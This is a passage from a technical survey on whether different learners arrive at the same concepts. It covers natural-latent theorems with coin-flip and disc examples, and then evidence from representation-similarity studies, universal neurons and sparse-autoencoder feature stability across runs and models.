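In the exact case, X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so any function of X₁ is independent of any function of X₂ given M. R is a function of X₁ and also of X₂, so given M it must be independent of itself, which is possible only if it is constant. Each value of M therefore allows only one value of R, so R is a function of M.

Suppose Alice and Bob have different models of the same two parts, X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both models give X₁ and X₂ the same joint distribution, and that each agent's latent satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is also redundant, it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent Bob uses. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

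No other latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. He could also use X₂, for the same reason. To be a function of Bob's latent in both cases, Alice's latent must be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

### Two thousand flips of a coin

Suppose someone flips a coin 2,000 times, knowing only that its bias (its probability of heads) is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Let X₁ be the first 1,000 flips and X₂ the second 1,000. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. Either batch also nearly determines the bias. If a batch has 700 heads, the estimated bias is 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.014.

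Wentworth and Lorell apply their theorem to a coarser variable, whether the first batch has more heads or more tails. The first batch determines this majority exactly, and the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, mostly from coins so nearly fair that the batches may disagree. By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias is uncertain about the majority by at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Adding the two batches' errors, 0 and 0.058, instead of doubling the larger one improves the bound to 0.058 bits.

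The majority is not a natural latent, however, because it fails mediation. A first batch with 950 heads and one with 550 have the same majority but lead to very different predictions for the second batch. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the majority accounts for only 0.94 of them.

The bias has the opposite problem. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) shows that a second long batch of flips always adds about half a bit of information about the bias, because doubling the number of flips halves the variance of the estimate. Here the first batch provides about 4.4 bits and the second adds about 0.5. With longer batches, the half-bit becomes a smaller share of the total but never disappears.

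Wentworth and Lorell's entropy condition requires rounding the bias, because specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits. Coarser rounding makes the rounded bias easier to recover from one batch but leaves more of the dependence between the batches unexplained. The bias is therefore a good approximate natural latent only to a limited precision.

### The same information in different coordinates

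The disc example shows how this guarantee relates to Theorem 1. Suppose two cameras photograph each disc against backgrounds that vary independently. Position and size together, as one latent, satisfy both conditions. Either photograph is enough to determine them, and once they are known, the two photographs are independent.

The scrambled pair of latent variables from program B also satisfies both conditions. Either photograph determines the pair, because the pair is a function of position and size. The photographs are independent given the pair, because the pair determines position and size. In general, if Λ is a natural latent and h is any invertible function, h(Λ) is also a natural latent.

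The guarantee is therefore compatible with Theorem 1. The latents of programs A and B are functions of each other, as the natural-latent theorem requires, but the theorem gives no basis for choosing between them. This is agreement up to any invertible map, the weakest of the degrees of agreement between training runs set out earlier.

Even so, the guarantee excludes some models that the likelihood allows. A latent that also recorded the background of the first photograph would fit the data equally well, but it would not be a natural latent. The guarantee therefore helps when learners might store different information, but in disentanglement a learner often has the right information in the wrong coordinates, as Nelson and colleagues' plain autoencoders did before ICA.

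Shared information may also be hard to use. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, give the example of a one-way permutation, an invertible function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even though its output contains exactly the same information as its input. Wentworth accepted the criticism that his results ignored how a learner encodes its concepts.

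### When concepts come apart

Position alone is not a natural latent of the two photographs, because they also share size. The conditions identify everything the photographs share, taken together, but do not divide it into concepts. Chan and colleagues give the example of a gear whose speed and temperature can both be estimated from any small patch. Any weighted sum of the two can also be estimated from any patch, so redundancy does not single out the two quantities that people would name.

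We can distinguish concepts when each is tied to its own parts of the world. If we add a thermometer and a speedometer to the gear, temperature is a natural latent of the patch and the thermometer, because either one reveals it and they share no other information once it is known. Speed is likewise a natural latent of the patch and the speedometer. A weighted sum of temperature and speed is not a natural latent of either pair, because neither instrument reveals it. This holds even if temperature and speed are correlated, for example because friction makes a faster gear hotter.

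Applied to each pair separately, the theorem implies that Alice's temperature variable must be a function of Bob's, and vice versa. One may use Celsius and the other Fahrenheit, but neither can mix in the speed. Only the order of the concepts and a relabelling of each one's values remain open, which is the harmless ambiguity that nonlinear ICA aims for. However, Alice and Bob have to agree on which parts of the world to compare. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents who want to communicate would still have to find out which words refer to natural latents of which parts, and that this is hard.

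In the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth makes the stronger claim that natural abstractions are approximately discrete. Two people might define snow slightly differently, but he doesn't expect their intuitive concepts of snow to be arbitrarily close without being the same. If concepts could differ that slightly, he argues, nobody could learn what a word means from a few examples.

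Chan and colleagues object that none of the theorems shows discreteness. Fast word learning is real evidence, but it comes from people, whose brains are very similar, so it is weaker evidence about other kinds of learner. Even people differ, as one commenter illustrates with traditional Polynesian navigators, who track the position of a third, sometimes imaginary, island against the stars. These navigators and Western sailors, who think in terms of maps, had great difficulty understanding each other's methods.

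Wentworth allows that minds may use different subsets of the natural abstractions. For example, people on a tropical island may have no concept of snow. This is reasonable, but it weakens the prediction. If every mismatch can count as a difference in subsets, the hypothesis implies little about which concepts two particular learners will share.

### Systems without a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell concede that a given system may have no natural latent, even an approximate one. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) explains why exact ones are rare, using two quantities from 1970s information theory. Gács–Körner common information is the entropy of the largest variable computable with certainty from either of the system's two parts. Wyner common information is the least information a latent can hold about the parts and still make them independent. The mutual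 information between the parts lies between these two quantities, and an exact natural latent exists only if all three are equal.

A little noise is enough to make the three quantities differ. If X₁ and X₂ are copies of one fair bit, all three equal one bit. If an independent random bit then replaces X₂ in 1 per cent of cases, the mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits, but the Gács–Körner information falls to zero, because every combination of values is now possible and X₁ no longer determines X₂ with certainty.

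The left and right edges of the discs have the same problem without any noise. One can get from any disc to any other by changing one edge at a time, so a variable that each edge determines on its own must be the same for all discs.

The reply is that approximate natural latents are enough, and for two Gaussian measurements with correlation ρ, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* works out how good they can be. It defines the redundancy error as the information that one measurement adds about the latent once the other is known. This is more lenient than Wentworth and Lorell's entropy, because it ignores any noise of the latent's own. If the latent satisfies mediation exactly, the redundancy error, averaged over the two measurements, is at least

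½ log₂(1 + ρ)

This error approaches half a bit as the measurements become nearly identical, but allowing some error in mediation reduces it. With a correlation of 0.99, both errors can be as low as 0.21 bits, about 7 per cent of the 2.8 bits that the measurements share. With a correlation of 0.5, both can be as low as 0.085 bits, but this is 41 per cent of the shared information. Approximate natural latents therefore describe the parts well only when the parts overlap strongly. When the parts share several features, the best approximate latent keeps the strongly correlated ones and drops the weak ones altogether, according to *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents*.

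### The division into parts

The definition also assumes a particular division into X₁ and X₂, and a different division can change whether a latent counts as natural. For example, a coin's bias is far from redundant over individual flips, because a single flip reveals little about it, but it is nearly redundant over batches of 1,000 flips. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations into a few large chunks, because the error bound they proved grows with the number of parts.

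Chan and colleagues describe a more troubling case. Two particles on a line are either both to the right of zero or both to the left, so the position of either one reveals the side. But physicists also describe such a system by the particles' centre of mass and the distance vector between them. In that description, only the centre of mass reveals the side, so the information is no longer redundant.

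Wentworth answers that the division into parts comes from physics. Influences travel locally, so it makes sense to treat nearby patches of space and time as parts and to avoid variables that mix several distant patches. Chan and colleagues remained sceptical, since the centre of mass of many particles is a reasonable variable that mixes distant patches.

Locality is a plausible assumption that very different learners could share. But it is still an assumption of the kind Locatello and colleagues called for, and it doesn't favour every concept people use. Wentworth and Lorell mention the colour of a bicycle, which can be read from many small patches of a photograph. The position of a disc is harder to read this way, because a patch of plain background reveals little about it.

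### Agents that almost agree

Real agents never make exactly the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell had hoped to prove that agents with a small KL divergence between their predictions have similar natural latents, but their *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample.

Let X₁ be a random message of a million bits and X₂ the output of a channel that carries it. Alice is almost certain that the channel copies the message perfectly, and assigns probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to the output being unrelated noise. Bob reverses these probabilities. In Alice's model, the message itself is a natural latent, with an error of about a billionth of a bit. In Bob's model, an empty latent is natural with about the same error, because X₁ and X₂ share almost no information. The KL divergence between the models is only about 50 bits in either direction, but their natural latents differ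 by a million bits.

This example rules out the general bound that Wentworth and Lorell wanted, much as Nielsen and colleagues' classifiers showed that close predictions do not ensure similar representations. But 50 bits is small only compared with a million. Using the channel once would show which agent was right, so two agents who had learned from the same channel would not disagree in this way. The example is more worrying for situations that neither agent has observed.

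As a repair, Wentworth and Lorell also suggest constructing the latent by redrawing each part at random given the others. In the channel example, the two agents' latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the message and the output. Wentworth and Lorell proved a general bound for this construction, but they call the bound mediocre, and it weakens as the number of parts grows.

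### What remains for training to select

Natural latents restrict the target, whereas the VAE's loss and the Adam optimizer affect which solution training selects. For example, a network might read the first 1,000 coin flips and predict the second 1,000, with all the information passing through an inner layer. If the predictions are exactly right, nothing else in the first batch could improve them, so the two batches are independent given the layer's activations. The layer therefore satisfies mediation, and it must determine any variable that each batch determines on its own. This holds for every architecture, optimizer and seed, provided the network predicts correctly.

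The layer may also store information that the second batch does not contain, such as the order of the first 1,000 flips. Wentworth and Lorell expect limited capacity to discourage this, and they expect systems that must handle unreliable inputs to favour redundant information. The theorem does not establish either of these claims about what training selects. Chan and colleagues noted in 2023 that no theorem had yet shown that learners under any particular selection pressure end up with natural abstractions.

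Training also determines the coordinates a network uses to represent a latent. One network might represent the coin's bias as a probability in a single unit, another as log-odds in a single unit, and a third as a pattern across hundreds of units. All three can make the same predictions, but a researcher examining one unit at a time would easily find the bias only in the first two.

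## Whether large networks share human-interpretable features

Researchers who study the internals of one large network hope that their findings will apply to others and that they can describe those findings in ordinary words. This hope depends on three claims, each of which could be true without the next: different networks represent the same inputs as similar, they share individual features, and people would recognize those features.

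In the disc example, one network might represent a disc by its position and size, and another by its left and right edges. With suitable scaling, these representations differ only by a rotation, so they give the same similarities between discs even though no coordinate of one matches a coordinate of the other. Two networks that both used the left edge and the Darmois rank would have matching features, but few people would think of that rank as a property of a disc.

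### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. Images and captions are like shadows of the same events, so a network trained on images and one trained on captions might arrive at the same model of those events.

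"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares vision models with language models using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, it lists the ten other images that the vision model places closest, and for the image's caption, the ten other captions that the language model places closest. The score is the average fraction of entries that the two lists share. It is 1 if the lists always agree, and about 0.01 if the representations are unrelated.

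Better language models had higher similarity scores with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to one another. But the scores between vision and language models reached only 0.16, meaning that fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours agreed. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining disagreement was noise or reflected major differences.

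They suggested three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few, larger networks can come closer to the best representation, and networks favour simple solutions. They also proved convergence for an idealized learner that has to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. Its best representation f satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

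where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together and c is a constant. If every event has exactly one image and exactly one caption, these probabilities are the same for images and captions, so both learners arrive at the same inner products. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real observations are not like this. For example, no image fully conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech".

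Even in the ideal case, equal inner products determine the vectors only up to a rotation or reflection. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) extends the theory to a family of self-supervised methods used in practice and also concludes that the solutions coincide up to a rotation. Reizinger and colleagues likewise regard identifiability theory as a partial explanation of the convergence. The theory supports the claim that networks learn the same similarities, but it gives no reason to expect them to share individual features.

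### Corrected scores and larger samples

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that large models can appear similar for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in two representations. It is 1 if the representations differ only by a rotation, a shift and a change of scale, but it isn't 0 if they are unrelated. For two independent sets of random Gaussian vectors, with d coordinates each and n inputs, CKA is about d/(n + d), which is 0.8 for 4,096 coordinates and 1,024 inputs. Real representations vary in fewer independent directions, so the inflation is smaller, but it still grows with width.

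Depth has a similar effect. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so deeper models have more chances of a high score by luck.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions and repeated the whole calculation, including the search over layers, many times. They then counted only the part of the real score that exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. This reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

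Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute the claim about distances. They found that correcting the maximum over layers can itself remove a trend. For one family of language models, the correction turned a rising trend in CKA into a falling one, but the trend kept its direction when they compared fixed layers. It therefore remains open whether networks converge on distances.

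Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the nearest-neighbour evidence depends on how many images are available for matching. In a small collection, both models may match a photograph of a car to the same other car only because there is nothing closer. Among millions of images, the vision model may match it to a car in the same pose, while the language model matches it to a caption about the same make of car.

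When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million images, the score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The score for vision and language stayed stable if the neighbour lists grew in proportion to the collection. Vision and language models thus seem to form the same broad categories but arrange items differently within them.

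Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer followed the original trend on reasoning benchmarks. Noisy captions may partly explain this. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) compares 21 language models with a vision model. The correlation between general knowledge and the nearest-neighbour score was 0.46 with the original Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful human-written descriptions. It was 0.59 after a language model shortened those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so length alone does not explain the difference. Mathematical skill did not correlate significantly with the score.

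Language models agree with each other much more than they agree with vision models, and agreement between language models matters more for transferring findings from one to another. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models descriptions of images from the same category, such as one breed of dog, and ranked the distances between the descriptions in each model. The rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 across model families.

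But some of this agreement may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. A random network tends to give similar inputs similar representations, so two random networks can agree without learning anything. Comparing the score with one from shuffled inputs would not rule out this kind of agreement, because shuffling breaks the match between inputs that it depends on. High similarity is therefore weak evidence of shared concepts unless untrained networks score much lower.

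### Neurons and sparse autoencoders

The simplest candidates for shared features are single neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds. They correlated the activations of every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens and found that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in another model. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that the share grows slowly with training, from under 5 per cent after 100,000 steps to nearly 6 per cent after 300,000.

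However, a single neuron may be the wrong unit. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature across many neurons and using each neuron for many features. Researchers call this superposition and use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate the features.

An SAE is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. It turns an activation vector h into a longer vector z, in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs h:

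z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is a direction in the larger network's activation space. Researchers treat each direction as a feature, and the corresponding entry of z as the strength of that feature in h. Training minimizes the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² while keeping z sparse. To keep z sparse, a ReLU SAE penalizes the sum of its entries, and a TopK SAE keeps only the k largest. For GPT-2, an SAE might describe each vector of 768 numbers using 64 out of 16,384 features.

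Sparsity breaks the symmetry between rotations, so SAEs trained on the same activations might all find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training pairs of TopK SAEs on identical data in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They then matched the features one to one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

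Two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, each with 32,768 features, shared 42 per cent of them. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30 per cent. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of one SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The number of features matters a great deal. In the table below, the 15-feature SAE comes from *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), the three SAEs for Google's Gemini come from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), and the last two come from Paulo and Belrose.

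| Network | Features in the SAE | Matched in a second run |
|---|---|---|
| ORZ-7B | 15 | 93.3% |
| Gemini | 512 | 91.8% |
| Gemini | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Gemini | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |

Sources define a match differently, so only rows from the same source are directly comparable. A stricter definition can give a far lower figure. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) requires matched features to be each other's nearest neighbours, and fewer than 4 per cent of features met this condition with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

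Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK ones. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of a network's activations, not a complete list of the features the network uses. They attribute the differences to the many local optima of the SAE's loss.

### Stable features and reproducible subspaces

An average does not show whether every feature is somewhat unreliable or only some are. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and, for each feature, counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a similar one. About 52 per cent of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

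The stable features matter more than the unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted features from the SAE's reconstruction and put the result back into GPT-2. They deleted four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often. Deleting stable features still did much more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

Stable and unstable features also differ in content. Automatically written descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9 per cent of unstable features and 11.3 per cent of stable ones, and phrases for 4.1 per cent of unstable features and 32 per cent of stable ones. A researcher who looks at an SAE's most influential features is therefore less affected by the choice of seed than one would expect from the 30 per cent figure.

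Stability depends on the type of SAE, as Paulo and Belrose found. The table compares four types with similar numbers of active features. HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work at several levels of sparsity, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| Type of SAE | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
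| HierarchicalTopK | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the SAE types that reconstructed better were less stable. Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8 per cent of TopK SAE features were still unstable. But Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, kept those most likely to reappear, and briefly trained a new SAE starting from them. The new SAE was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed about as well.

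Unstable features aren't simply noise, because they occupy the same part of the activation space in different runs, even though each run divides that part differently. Directions that capture most of the variation among one run's unstable features capture nearly as much of the variation among another's.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this could happen even when the true features are known. They built a synthetic model with 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, giving 80 features generic directions and placing the other 20 in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. The SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly in every run. The 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs placed them in similar subspaces.

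The difference is geometric. Any vector in a plane is a sum of positive multiples of the two nearest directions on either side of it, so many sets of directions can reconstruct the plane's contribution almost equally well. But the data still contain some information about the true directions. If the eight features are drawn uniformly, exactly one of the 20 is present in about a third of the activations, where its direction isn't mixed with the others'. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the true features by grouping examples in which only one unstable feature was active. So this ambiguity, unlike the one in Theorem 1, comes at least partly from what the SAE's training selects.

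The synthetic model shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that it explains the unstable features in GPT-2. Those features are far less concentrated than features in a plane, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that some unstable features may have other causes.

### Features of different networks

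Every SAE seed experiment described so far compares several SAEs trained on one network. The network's activations are the same for every seed, so the differences come entirely from the SAEs. If SAEs trained separately on two networks yield different features, part of that difference would have appeared with only one network, and the two networks' own features could still be identical.

One way around this is to match features first and then compare how they are arranged. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for pairs of models such as Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They paired each feature in one model's SAE with the feature in the other's whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They then compared the geometric relations among the paired features in each model,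 using measures that ignore rotation. In the middle layers, the arrangements were much more similar than for random pairings.

Before measuring this, however, they removed features that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, and pairs of features whose most strongly activating tokens shared no keyword. The result therefore shows that features which already correspond are arranged similarly, but not how many correspond. Most of the models they compared in detail also came from the same families, which makes agreement more likely.

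Another approach is to train a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, on two networks together. Each feature has one direction in each network, and it belongs mainly to one network if its direction there is much longer. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) applies this method to a conventional language model and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. Of about 23,000 features, 82 per cent counted as shared. But the paper reports that the standard training objective overestimates sharing when the two networks' activations differ substantially. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes the same bias, which probably arises because a shared feature takes up one place in the dictionary and reduces the error for both networks.

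In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on four roughly billion-parameter language models from different developers. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share the same list of features. The shared dictionary explained 80.3 per cent of the variance in the models' activations, compared with 83.1 per cent for separate SAEs. For a given piece of text, an average of 59 of the 128 strongest features from each model's encoder were common to all four models.

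Training encouraged this overlap because it made the models use the same features for each piece of text and rewarded each model's features for reconstructing the other models' activations. The small loss of accuracy is more informative, because it shows that one shared description fits the four networks nearly as well as their separate ones. A linear relation between the networks would make this possible, but it does not fully explain the result, since the shared features predicted one model's activations from another's better than the best linear map did.

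Ognev and colleagues then fixed the dictionary and trained only an encoder and a decoder for a new model, Hunyuan-1.8B. The dictionary's features reconstructed the new model's activations as well as a dedicated SAE did. This is good evidence that the dictionary isn't just a compromise between the four original models. But separately trained SAEs usually don't find a common description like this.

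The models also use the shared features somewhat differently. Ognev and colleagues scored how well each feature reflected the model's input and how strongly it affected the output. Between models, the average correlation was 0.52 for the input scores and 0.48 for the output scores. Someone who learns what a feature responds to in one model can therefore make a reasonable guess about its effect in another, but would have to check.

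### Features that people recognize

Researchers usually test whether a feature is recognizable by having a language model describe it from examples, then checking how well the description predicts when the feature is active. By this test, features that reappear across runs tend to be easier to interpret. Paulo and Belrose found that features shared by more SAEs scored higher, and in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, 4.5 times as many stable features as unstable ones had a perfect score. Gurnee and colleagues' universal neurons also tend to be easier to interpret.

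However, many features that appear in only one run are also easy to describe. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, with a description that scored 0.865 out of 1. The most similar feature in the other SAE was unrelated. We therefore can't assume that another run would contain a feature just because people can recognize it.

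A good description of a feature does not show that the network has learned it. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and automatic descriptions of the resulting features could still score highly. Stable features almost disappeared in the random network, however, so testing whether features are reproducible can distinguish it from a trained network even when their descriptions score well.

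Many features have no clear description. In Ognev and colleagues' evaluation, only 4 to 10 per cent of the labels for ordinary SAEs and 10.6 per cent of those for the shared dictionary met a strict standard of clarity. The labelling method may have caused some of the failures. Descriptions that were clear in one model usually stayed clear in the others, with an average score of 0.85. The researchers also searched for features from 13 families of concepts that earlier work had reported. Most candidates did not respond to the concept in all four models, or responded to a related topic instead. The few that passed included a feature for evaluative language that worked in both languages tested.

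These tests start from the network and check whether people can name what they find in it. Other comparisons start from human judgements. Huh and colleagues, for example, reproduced an earlier finding that language models place colours at distances similar to those people perceive. A representation learned from how often colours occur together in images gave roughly the same layout. This is evidence that text alone can convey how similar people find two colours. But the similarities between colours do not determine which axes describe them. People can describe the same colours by their amounts of red, green and blue or by hue, saturation and brightness.

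*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) is the most direct challenge to the idea that good performance leads to recognizable features. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations. A representation is fractured if the information behind a single concept is split into disconnected pieces, and entangled if behaviours that should be independent influence one another.

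Their evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single image. Some evolved in an open-ended search, and others learned to draw the same images by gradient descent. Although the outputs matched, the evolved networks were much more orderly internally, while the trained ones were fractured and entangled. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) interprets such networks as observationally equivalent but responding differently to interventions on their internal variables. The experiment shows that the method used to find a network can affect its internal organization without changing its output.

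A network that has to draw only one image is a weaker guide to large networks, because it is never trained on variations in the image's parts, so its training doesn't reward representing them separately. Language models train on an enormous variety of text, and Huh and colleagues expect such variety to leave fewer workable representations. The stable features in GPT-2 also suggest that ordinary training can produce some orderly structure. Neither point rules out fracturing, because an SAE could find a clear feature for a concept while the network handles the same concept elsewhere by other means. To detect that, researchers would have to change the feature and check whether the network's behaviour changes wherever the concept matters.
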